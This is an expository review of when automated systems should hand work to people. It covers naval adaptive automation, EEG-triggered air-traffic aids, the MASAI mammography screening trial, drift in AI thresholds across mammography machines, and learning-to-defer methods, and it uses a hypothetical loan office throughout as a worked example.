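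A rise in the number of tracks should increase the operator's load before it affects performance, so the trigger's load counts give warning of work to come, while its performance measures show when the operator needs help. The cause of the trouble can also guide the kind of help. Many tracks still waiting for a first look suggest that the operator is short of time, while many "unknown" tracks suggest a shortage of data, which taking over the operator's tasks would not fix. De Greef and Arciszewski call for more study of how the load counts relate to performance and set no numerical threshold for moving work.

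### Testing the naval signals

In a first experiment, 18 students used a simplified command workstation without adaptive help in three scenarios and rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds. The scenarios contained 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Ratings rose significantly at each step. This supports using these counts to measure workload, but volume and complexity rose together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

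The second experiment used eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy, four warfare officers and four assistants, on a simulated ship. It mainly compared adaptive with non-adaptive automation under high workload. Participants performed clearly better with the adaptive version, but their reported workload and trust did not differ. The triggers relied mainly on performance measures and less on the load model, so this comparison did not test the full combination.

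De Greef and Arciszewski then analysed the runs without adaptive help. The smuggling scenarios contained a larger share of ambiguous tracks than the conventional warfare scenarios. They also had more tracks waiting for identification and more alerts awaiting attention, and operators responded to alerts more slowly. The two types of scenario differed most in the first few minutes, when the smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks and more alerts. The signals could therefore show roughly when an operator would need help.

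However, the participants did not report a higher workload in the harder scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to participants limiting their attention to a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other tracks unidentified. One participant said that his rating should have been five for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work. A loan reviewer who reads only the first page of each file might likewise report a comfortable workload. De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that triggers should include performance rather than rely only on measures of workload.

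Warfare officers left more alerts waiting than their assistants did, mainly in the harder scenarios. The suggested reason is that officers are trained to concentrate on possible threats and normally leave the easier tracks to an assistant, but they had no assistant in these one-person runs. A trigger based on unanswered alerts could therefore activate when an officer is prioritising sensibly rather than overloaded.

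### Disagreement as a substitute for accuracy

The naval design treats growing disagreement between the operator and the machine as a sign of trouble with the operator. That is reasonable if the machine keeps its picture up to date while a busy person falls behind. But disagreement also grows if the machine makes more mistakes.

Suppose the loan office has an underwriter decide a sample of applications without seeing the system's answers. Let a be the system's error rate, as before, and u the underwriter's. If their errors are independent, the two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

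a(1 − u) + u(1 − a) = a + u − 2au.

With invented error rates, this gives:

| Conditions | System wrong (a) | Underwriter wrong (u) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6.8% |
| System after drift | 0.20 | 0.02 | 21.2% |
| Overloaded underwriter | 0.05 | 0.18 | 21.2% |

The last two rows have the same rate of disagreement but need opposite remedies. The office should send the underwriter more applications after drift and fewer when the underwriter is overloaded. If the office followed the naval interpretation after drift, it would respond to the underwriter's correct rejections of the system's answers by giving the system more to decide.

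Workload can help distinguish these cases. If disagreement triples while the queue is at its normal length, the system is the more likely cause. If the queue has also tripled, the cause may be the underwriter. Neither inference is safe when a single event, such as a recession, both changes the applicants and lengthens the queue. The office could then ask a senior underwriter to settle a random sample of the disagreements and count how often the system and the underwriter were each right.

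Looking for disagreement between person and machine also misses errors that both make. An approve-or-reject decision has only one wrong answer, so when both are wrong they agree. Relying on the same forged payslip makes shared errors more common than they would be if the two erred independently, just as a false radar reading could mislead both a ship's computer and its crew.

Copying hides errors as well. Suppose the underwriter sees the system's answer first and adopts it without thought on three of every four applications. Disagreement after drift would then be about 5%, lower than in normal conditions, even though the system makes four times as many mistakes. The naval design avoids part of this problem by storing the two views separately, but the person can still see the machine's view at any time by pressing a key. Disagreement is better evidence when the person records an answer before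 seeing the machine's.

### Brain activity and self-reports

Physiological triggers measure the person more directly. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested one on 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse who were finishing three years of training. EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and the researchers used these recordings to train a classifier and set a personal threshold. In this calibration data, the classifier distinguished easy from hard traffic with an average accuracy of 75%. During the test, the system averaged its workload score over 30 seconds to avoid switching too often.

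When the score passed the threshold, the display hid aircraft irrelevant to the controller's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings easier to notice. The controller still made every decision.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aids available and one without. The aids came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part. With them, the EEG score in the hard part was lower and the students responded faster. The students' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly. The lower EEG score is weaker evidence than the faster responses, because the same score controlled the aids. The study had no yoked group and no condition with the aids always on, so it can't show that brain activity was a better trigger than the number of aircraft would have been.

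How much of a task the system transfers can matter as much as the measure that triggers the transfer. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared performance and heart rate as triggers, each with either a complete or a partial transfer of the task. Adaptive allocation generally reduced errors, but the heart-rate trigger with partial transfer produced nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations.

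Researchers have more recently studied which states make people worse at taking over from a machine. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. It handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly, and the students had to catch the other six. Every three minutes, the task paused while the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement.

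Students with the more extensive automation caught about as many of its failures as the other group, but took 12 seconds longer to resolve them. Across both groups, each point of workload above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, lowered the odds of catching a failure by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. Greater trust than usual raised the odds by a factor of 1.36.

Several of these results differ from those of an earlier experiment by the same group, in which workload had no effect and greater trust made students slower to take over. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better sense of what the automation will get right. Such inconsistent results would give an organisation little basis for a fixed trigger that used reported trust.

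### Overload and doubt at the same time

The workload result matters for any rule that sends cases to a person when the machine's output is uncertain. If applications surge during a period of drift, an overload trigger would move them to the system, while a drift trigger would move them to the reviewers.

The loan office can compare the costs. Suppose 200 simple applications arrive on a day after drift, when the system gets 20% of them wrong. Reviewers can review 100 carefully, with a 2% error rate, but if they review all 200, their error rate rises to 12%. A review still costs 10 and a wrong decision 100.

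| Policy for the day | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Review all 200 | 4,400 |
| Let the system decide all 200 | 4,000 |
| Review 100 carefully and automate the rest | 3,200 |

Reviewing half the applications is the cheapest of the three options, even though the system is unreliable, because the reviewers stay accurate on the ones they see.

The office must then choose which applications to release. It would release those that matter least to the reviewers' understanding of the whole situation under global aiding, or those on which review removes the least error under the cost rule. The choices can differ because a few routine applications might show reviewers what the system is getting wrong, even if checking them prevents few losses.

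Unlike a ship facing a missile, the office can also hold the other 100 applications until reviewers have time. Carefully reviewing a held application costs 12 plus the cost of the delay, while letting the system decide it costs 20. Holding is therefore cheaper as long as the delay costs less than 8 per application and the surge ends soon enough for the reviewers to catch up.

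## Breast cancer screening: one or two radiologists, depending on a risk score

Most experiments on adaptive automation used small groups of students in simulators. Breast cancer screening has provided a much larger test of a rule that uses a score to set the amount of human review. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomised more than 100,000 women to compare such a rule with usual practice.

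Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and they *recall* a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so most second readings only confirm a normal result. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

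### The rule and what the score measures

The trial used Transpara, a commercial AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks. The riskiest 1% of examinations had an extra flag, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

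The score estimates the chance of cancer, not the chance that the first radiologist is wrong. But a radiologist can only miss a cancer that is present, so a second reader is more likely to help where cancer is common. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 past examinations from Norway, each read by two radiologists without AI. The last column below counts cancers that the radiologists found at screening or that were diagnosed within two years.

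| Score | Radiologists in MASAI | AI marks | Cancers per 1,000 examinations in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 1.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 4.4 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 61 |

The score therefore concentrates second readings where most of the cancers are. It is much worse at picking out the cancers that radiologists miss. Of the 200 Norwegian cancers that were found only after screening, 110 had a score below 10, so under MASAI's rule a single radiologist would have read those images.

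### The results

The researchers recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. They analysed 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, who had standard double reading without AI. Before each session, the 16 participating radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they knew which group they were reading.

The screening and workload figures in the table come from Hernström and colleagues. The rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, come from the trial's final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

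| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338, or 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110, or 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1,027, or 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772, or 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 765, or 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
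| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they recalled almost the same number of women who did not have cancer. They also often overruled the system. It gave 7.2% of examinations a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of all women and 38.9% of those with the extra flag.

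### Why interval cancers are the better test

A count of cancers found at screening leaves out the ones that radiologists missed. It can also make a screening method look better than it is, because some of the cancers found would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are found after a normal screening result and are typically more aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate of interval cancers is a very good surrogate for breast cancer deaths.

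Some interval cancers grow quickly after a normal mammogram, so not all of them are reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%). The other 82 sets of images still looked normal.

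MASAI's designers chose a sample of 100,000 women so that they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 1.18, just below their margin of 1.20, so a rise of that size is unlikely. But the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers fell, because the confidence interval is also consistent with no change or a moderate increase. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates the result.

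Gommers and colleagues also report higher *sensitivity*, the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. It was 80.5% (76.4–84.2) with AI support and 73.8% (68.9–78.3) with double reading. Most of this difference comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be ones that the control group's next screening would find, some may never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance.

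There is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group found 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, but no more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are least likely to progress. In Allegretto's AuntMinnie article, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång said the team plans to study the next screening round.

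### What the trial did not test

The two groups differed in more than the number of readers, because radiologists in the AI group also saw scores and marks and had instructions about the extra flag. Removing a second reader is unlikely to have raised detection by itself, so this help probably led to the extra cancers being found, while the triage rule reduced the work. But no group had triage without the marks and scores, so we don't know how the rule alone would have changed the number of cancers found.

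The designers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that low scores would reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores would reduce missed cancers. Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's images to see whether this happened.

MASAI also had no comparison group like the yoked groups in the adaptive-automation experiments. A group in which a random 7% of examinations got a second reading, with radiologists seeing the same marks and scores, could have shown how much the choice of examinations mattered. The Norwegian figures suggest that choosing by score would easily beat choosing at random, but they don't show how often a second radiologist catches what the first one missed.

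At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial compared one reader with two. It did not test letting a system decide alone, as the loan office does with most applications. It also used one AI version, one model of mammography machine and a single cut-off that the designers set in advance and did not adjust as conditions changed.

With AI support, detection was 20% higher among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system, although chance could also explain the difference. If they did learn, the benefit of a second reading at a given score may have changed during the trial.

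### When a machine or its software changes the score

Transpara's supplier calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, while in Norway 10.1% did with the same version. The women's ages and the make of machine both differed, so the cause is uncertain. If a full tenth of MASAI's examinations had scored 10, the workload would have changed little, with readings falling by about 43% instead of 44%.

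Much larger shifts have occurred elsewhere. In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran an AI system called Mia on 55,916 past examinations. Used alone at its preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service had recalled. The supplier then fitted a threshold to local data. With that threshold, the recall rate jumped at a different date on each of four mammography machines, although the AI system had not changed. The image files showed that each jump followed an upgrade to the machine's software.

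With the local threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The human first readers showed no comparable jump. The solution was to use a threshold of 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for those taken after it, on Mia's scale from 0 to 1.

On examinations outside the calibration data, the two thresholds cut the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. The share of screen-detected cancers that Mia flagged fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, still above the first readers' 86.1%. This is a simple rule that adapts to the operating regime, which is identified by the machine's software version. However, the researchers tested it only on past images. Mia would also still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first readers did.

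A single threshold can also flag too few cases. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial system on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three makes of machine. They compared a single threshold of 23, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a separate threshold for each machine. Sensitivity here includes cancers diagnosed within a year of screening.

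| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With separate thresholds, the system flagged 12.7% of examinations instead of 18.6%, and overall sensitivity rose from 83.8% to 85.4%. On the Philips machine, it still did poorly compared with radiologists working without AI, who had found 94.3% of the cancers there. The estimate is rough, because only 35 women examined on that machine had cancer, and Blum and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on the same data. They conclude that a programme may need to stop using an AI system on some machines. They also warn that radiologists who read images from several machines could wrongly dismiss a finding because of a low score, unless they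 know that images from one of the machines get lower scores.

Staff would soon notice a large number of recalls, as in Scotland, but they could mistake the Philips result at the single threshold for efficiency. Under a rule like MASAI's, downward drift in scores is more dangerous than upward drift. If the share of examinations scoring 10 tripled, the programme would still save about 37% of readings. A fall in that share would save a few more readings, but some women with cancer would lose their second reader and perhaps the AI marks as well.

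The correction for one AI system may be wrong for another. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems using Swedish images from one manufacturer's machines, then applied them to images from another's. Thresholds from GE images raised the false-positive rate on Philips images by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Thresholds from Philips images lowered cancer detection on GE images by 13% to 33%. The threshold therefore had to be higher for Philips images than for GE images in this simulation, whereas in Switzerland it had to be lower.

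Updating the AI can change which examinations get a second reader without much effect on how many do. Larsen and colleagues compared the MASAI version of Transpara with a newer one on the Norwegian images. With the newer version, the share of examinations scoring 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, while the share of screen-detected cancers with that score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, but 23 of these cancers moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it.

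### Resetting a threshold before the outcomes are known

Interval cancers are too rare and appear too slowly to guide routine threshold adjustments. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method, which they tested with Google's mammography AI at two London screening services. They first set the system's thresholds using images from about 2016, then had it read new images in the background, without influencing the women's care. After two weeks, they checked its recall rate against a target of no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's, then reset the thresholds.

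| Service | AI recall rate, first period | First reader | AI recall rate after reset | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Only the first service met the target. Newer machines were one likely cause of the original mismatch. In an earlier part of the study, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. The mix of women and the radiologists' habits had also changed. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to correct moderate drift, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the AI.

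Recall rates are available within days, but they don't show whether the extra recalls are cancers or false alarms. More women had cancer in the period after the reset, which would justify some of the extra recalls. The human rate is a useful comparison only if the radiologists' standards stay the same. Accuracy is much harder to track. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one group of women requires at least 150 screen-detected cancers, and their whole deployment included 73.

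*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal to borrow statistical process control from manufacturing. A hospital would set limits for normal variation in the AI's inputs and results, and investigate when a figure falls outside them. It would make sense for a screening programme to keep separate figures for each machine and software version, much as ISO tells factories to treat each production process separately.

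A programme can check a new version of the AI before using it by running the old and new versions on the same stored images, as Larsen and colleagues did. It can't check a new mammography machine this way because nobody has images of the same women from both the old and new machines, so it has to collect new images before it can set the threshold. Until then, it could have two radiologists read every examination from the new machine.

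## Learning to defer: training a system to hand over the cases a person handles better

The MASAI trial used a cut-off, set by hand, on a cancer-risk score, which is only an indirect measure of whether a second reader would help. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, instead trains the oversight trigger on past cases and a person's answers to them, so that it picks out the cases the person handles better than the system.

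Deferring a case means escalating it to someone who decides it without a draft answer from the machine. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, prefer this arrangement because people given an AI system's answer as a second opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong. For the loan office, the relevant figure is therefore u, the underwriter's error rate working unaided, rather than h, the error rate after reviewing the system's decision.

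### The loss and the optimal rule

Much later work on learning to defer builds on Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Each training example consists of an input x, the true label y and the expert's answer m. For a loan, these are the application, whether the borrower repaid, and what the underwriter predicted. An ordinary classifier has one output per label, and Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output.

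Let r be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides, and let I(...) be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The system's loss on a case is then

(1 − r) · I(model wrong) + r · I(expert wrong).

The average loss is lowest if the model defers whenever

P(expert right, given x) ≥ P(model's best answer right, given x).

The expert may know things that are missing from the model's input x, such as what an applicant told the underwriter on the phone. The model can't use that information, but it can learn which kinds of application the underwriter tends to get right.

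Minimising this loss directly is impractical. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, but here a small change usually leaves every decision as it was, so the slope is zero. The problem is hard for other methods too. Mozannar and colleagues studied linear models, in which one straight boundary separates the labels and another separates the deferred cases. They proved that even when some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

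### A loss that training can minimise

Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a *surrogate*, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. The model converts its scores into positive outputs p that add up to one, and the surrogate for each example is

−log p(y) − I(expert right) · log p(defer).

The first term falls as the output for the true label rises. The second applies only to examples the expert got right, and it falls as the "defer" output rises. The outputs sum to one, so the two terms compete on those examples. On examples the expert got wrong, training only improves the model's own answer.

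Suppose that, among applications with the same inputs, 70% of borrowers repay and 30% default, and the underwriter judges 80% of them correctly. The average surrogate loss on these applications is

−0.70 log p(repay) − 0.30 log p(default) − 0.80 log p(defer).

The weights add up to 1.80, and the loss is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight. That gives 0.39 for "repay", 0.17 for "default" and 0.44 for "defer", so the application goes to the underwriter. If the underwriter were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would decide. Both results agree with the optimal rule, because 80% is above 70% and 60% is below it.

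Mozannar and Sontag proved that this agreement is general. A model that reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss makes the same decisions as the optimal rule, a property called *consistency*. The proof assumes that the model can represent any function, and it doesn't establish how much data training needs. The guarantee can fail with a restricted model. Mozannar and colleagues built a case in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors, but earlier methods, including this surrogate, failed to find a good pair. They proposed a new surrogate that avoids the problem, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extended that kind of guarantee to several experts.

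### A test with human answers

One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and horses. Of these, 10,000 each had labels from about fifty crowdworkers. Mozannar and Sontag drew their expert's answers from these labels, which made the expert right 95.2% of the time. To imitate a shortage of expert answers, they trained a model to predict the expert's errors using the answers on only 5,000 photographs. They then used its predictions in place of the missing answers for 50,000 more. They tested on the remaining 5,000 and repeated the experiment over ten random splits.

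The comparison method, proposed by Raghu and colleagues, trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately, then assigned each case to the classifier or the expert, whichever had the higher estimated confidence.

| Method | Accuracy of the whole system | Share decided by the classifier | Classifier's accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned deferral | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
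| Separate models | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

Learned deferral beat the expert working alone by about one percentage point, while the separate models only matched the expert. But learned deferral also sent the expert more than twice as many images, so part of its advantage may come from the extra human work. The loss included no penalty for consulting the expert.

Joint training can also help when data are scarce, because the classifier can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. In a test with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, learned deferral reached 70.1% accuracy with 2,000 training images, compared with 62.3% for separate models.

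Dividing the work can also shift errors onto particular people. In an experiment on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when the more confident of the two decided. Their own method did not do significantly better. Mozannar and colleagues later showed how to require equal error rates across groups during training.

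### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the model with the expert most likely to be right on the case. The usual surrogate loss adds a "defer" output and a second term for each expert. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss can make the classifier worse as the number of experts grows.

In the loan example, with ten underwriters who are each right 80% of the time, the weights add up to 9 instead of 1.80. The best outputs for "repay" and "default" shrink to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them falls from 0.22 to 0.04. A model that learns from limited data can easily put two outputs this close in the wrong order.

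Liu and colleagues fix this by including, for each training example, only the expert the model currently scores highest among those who got it right. The weights then add up to no more than 2, however many experts there are, and the gap in the example stays at 0.20 or more.

They tested both losses on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with simulated experts who each knew certain dog breeds best. As the number of experts increased from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the usual loss and fell from 42.1% to 41.3% with the new one. On microscope images labelled by real annotators, going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the usual loss and lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with the new one.

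The best choice of expert can also depend on what information the expert gets. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both. For each expert, their optimal rule finds which source of information, if any, gives the lowest total of expected error cost and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs 100 and audited accounts cost 15. A generalist charges 10 and is wrong 30% of the time without the accounts and 5% with them. A specialist charges 20 and is wrong 12% of the time without the accounts and 5% with them. The rule picks the generalist with the accounts, at an expected total of 30. If the accounts were unavailable, it would pick the specialist, at 32 compared with 40 for the generalist.

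| Expert | Expected cost without accounts | Expected cost with accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 40 | 30 |
| Specialist | 32 | 40 |

Without the accounts, the office should choose the specialist, but the best option is to buy the accounts and give them to the generalist. In tests on two datasets, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues' method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried. Their training procedure records how every expert answers with each piece of information it buys. That is easy if the experts are programs, but a person who has already judged a file can't judge it afresh.

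### Complexity and regime as inputs

A learned rule doesn't need a separate threshold for complex tasks. If x includes the number of income sources and co-signers, the rule can learn whether underwriters do better or worse than the model as these numbers increase. For the car loans that Jansen and colleagues studied, where people did worse on complex applications, such a rule would probably leave more of those applications to the model. The training data would need to include enough complex applications with underwriters' answers.

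An organisation can give the system the regime as another input or train a separate model for each regime. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. Their simulated radiologist became less accurate during each day and partly recovered after midday. They took this pattern from a study of radiology residents and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that the system ranks an image with a given finding above one without it.

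| Deferral rule | One model for the whole week | A separate model for each weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores time within the sequence | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Separate "defer" output for each time step | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| Uses the expert's recent record | 0.830 | 0.836 |

Training a separate model for each weekday barely helped by itself, because accuracy changed mostly within the day. Separate models help only if they are split where error rates change, and each may have less data to learn from.

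Mou and colleagues also used data from three real image annotators whose accuracy had fallen during a session. When they replayed one annotator's answers, a rule that ignored time reached 87.7% accuracy and one with a "defer" output for each time step reached 92.2%. However, they had derived the accuracy curve for training from the same 200 answers, so the second rule's training in effect already included the annotator's decline. The gain for the third annotator was too small to distinguish from chance.

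Feedback on the expert's answers added little to the timetable learned in training. In the simulations based on these annotators, withholding all of it worsened results by at most 0.36 percentage points. When Mou and colleagues added a temporary drop in the expert's accuracy that was absent from training, feedback improved results by up to 0.58 points. Feedback is more useful when people depart from their usual pattern, but the benefit was still modest.

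*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) links an expert's tiredness to workload rather than time. Each deferred case adds one to the workload, and the expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then declines. Deferring an easy case now can therefore make the expert less accurate on a hard one later, so the deferral rule has to account for later cases. In one test, the classifier was right 65% of the time, while the simulated experts' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and could fall to 40% to 50%. The rule outperformed four earlier methods whatever share of cases went to the experts. The simulated experts tired according to the kind of curve used in training and never recovered during a session, so the result may not hold for people who take breaks.

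### Getting the expert's answers

All these methods require data on how well the expert does on cases that the model would normally keep. A deployed system doesn't collect this data, because the expert answers only the deferred cases. As *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) points out, the losses of experts who weren't consulted are generally unavailable. The loan office could collect this data by having underwriters decide a random sample of all applications unaided.

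The cost of training grows with the number of experts, because standard training needs every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes algorithms that choose which experts to ask about each training example. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), as described in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), treat the missing answers as unknowns and estimate them during training. Such methods reduce the number of answers an organisation must buy, but they can't show how an expert performs on a kind of case that no expert has judged.

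Staff also change. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Tailor and colleagues (2024) developed a method that adapts to experts who were not part of the system's training. If a system has stopped deferring to a familiar expert who was doing badly, it gets no evidence when that expert improves, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to gather some. They also warn that human oversight shrinks when a system takes over more cases because it rates the expert as unreliable, even if the rating is wrong, and they recommend that experts keep the power to override the system.

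### Reviewers' time

The basic loss counts only errors. If the underwriter is right 72% of the time and the model 70%, the optimal rule defers, even if the review costs more than the improvement is worth. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a cost per deferral, which turns their rule into the office's cost-based threshold with u in place of h. But Liu and colleagues note that adding this cost to the usual surrogate losses makes the classifier learn less well. Researchers have addressed this problem with other training methods.

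Other designs limit the amount of human work directly. Mozannar and colleagues cap the share of cases that the model may defer. Zhang and colleagues set a lower limit as well as an upper one, so that people keep taking part. Neither approach prevents a backlog, because a system that defers 10% of cases over a month can still send reviewers more than they can handle in one afternoon.

### Cases from a different regime

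A learned rule relies on estimates from its training period, so it can keep automating cases after drift has made the system worse at them. A fixed threshold on an outdated confidence score has the same problem.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) examined this risk with 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease. It compared two learned methods with five that defer when a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Even on ordinary test images, one learned method mostly deferred those that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. On images with added noise, the same method tended to defer cases the model had right and keep those it had wrong.

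Some uncertainty thresholds performed better. The best used SWAG, which measures how much the answer varies between slightly different versions of the same network. Another common measure did badly throughout. None of the seven methods classified photographs from a camera new to the models well enough for deferral to be worth testing. The two learned methods used a fixed penalty for deferring and no expert answers. The study therefore shows that a trained "defer" output can fail on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't test estimates of human accuracy.

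A system can also try to infer the regime while it runs. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one for forecasting, in which a hidden regime determines how the outcome and the experts' forecasts vary together. The system learns these relationships from an archive of every expert's forecasts. In use, it receives only the forecast of the expert it consults, but it uses that forecast and the eventual outcome to update its estimates of the other experts as well. It therefore doesn't rely on an outdated record when an expert returns after an absence.

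On simulated data with changing regimes, allowing for the changes cut the cost by 43%. On stable data it made almost no difference, with a cost of 0.116 against 0.114 for a model with a single regime. On three real datasets, the system had a lower average cost than eight alternatives, and it consulted experts less often as their fees rose. The experts in those tests were forecasting programs, and the true value arrived after every forecast. Loan outcomes, by contrast, can arrive so late that the regime has changed again.

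## A moderation queue whose classifier becomes less reliable

A cap on deferrals doesn't prevent backlogs, which online platforms face on a very large scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

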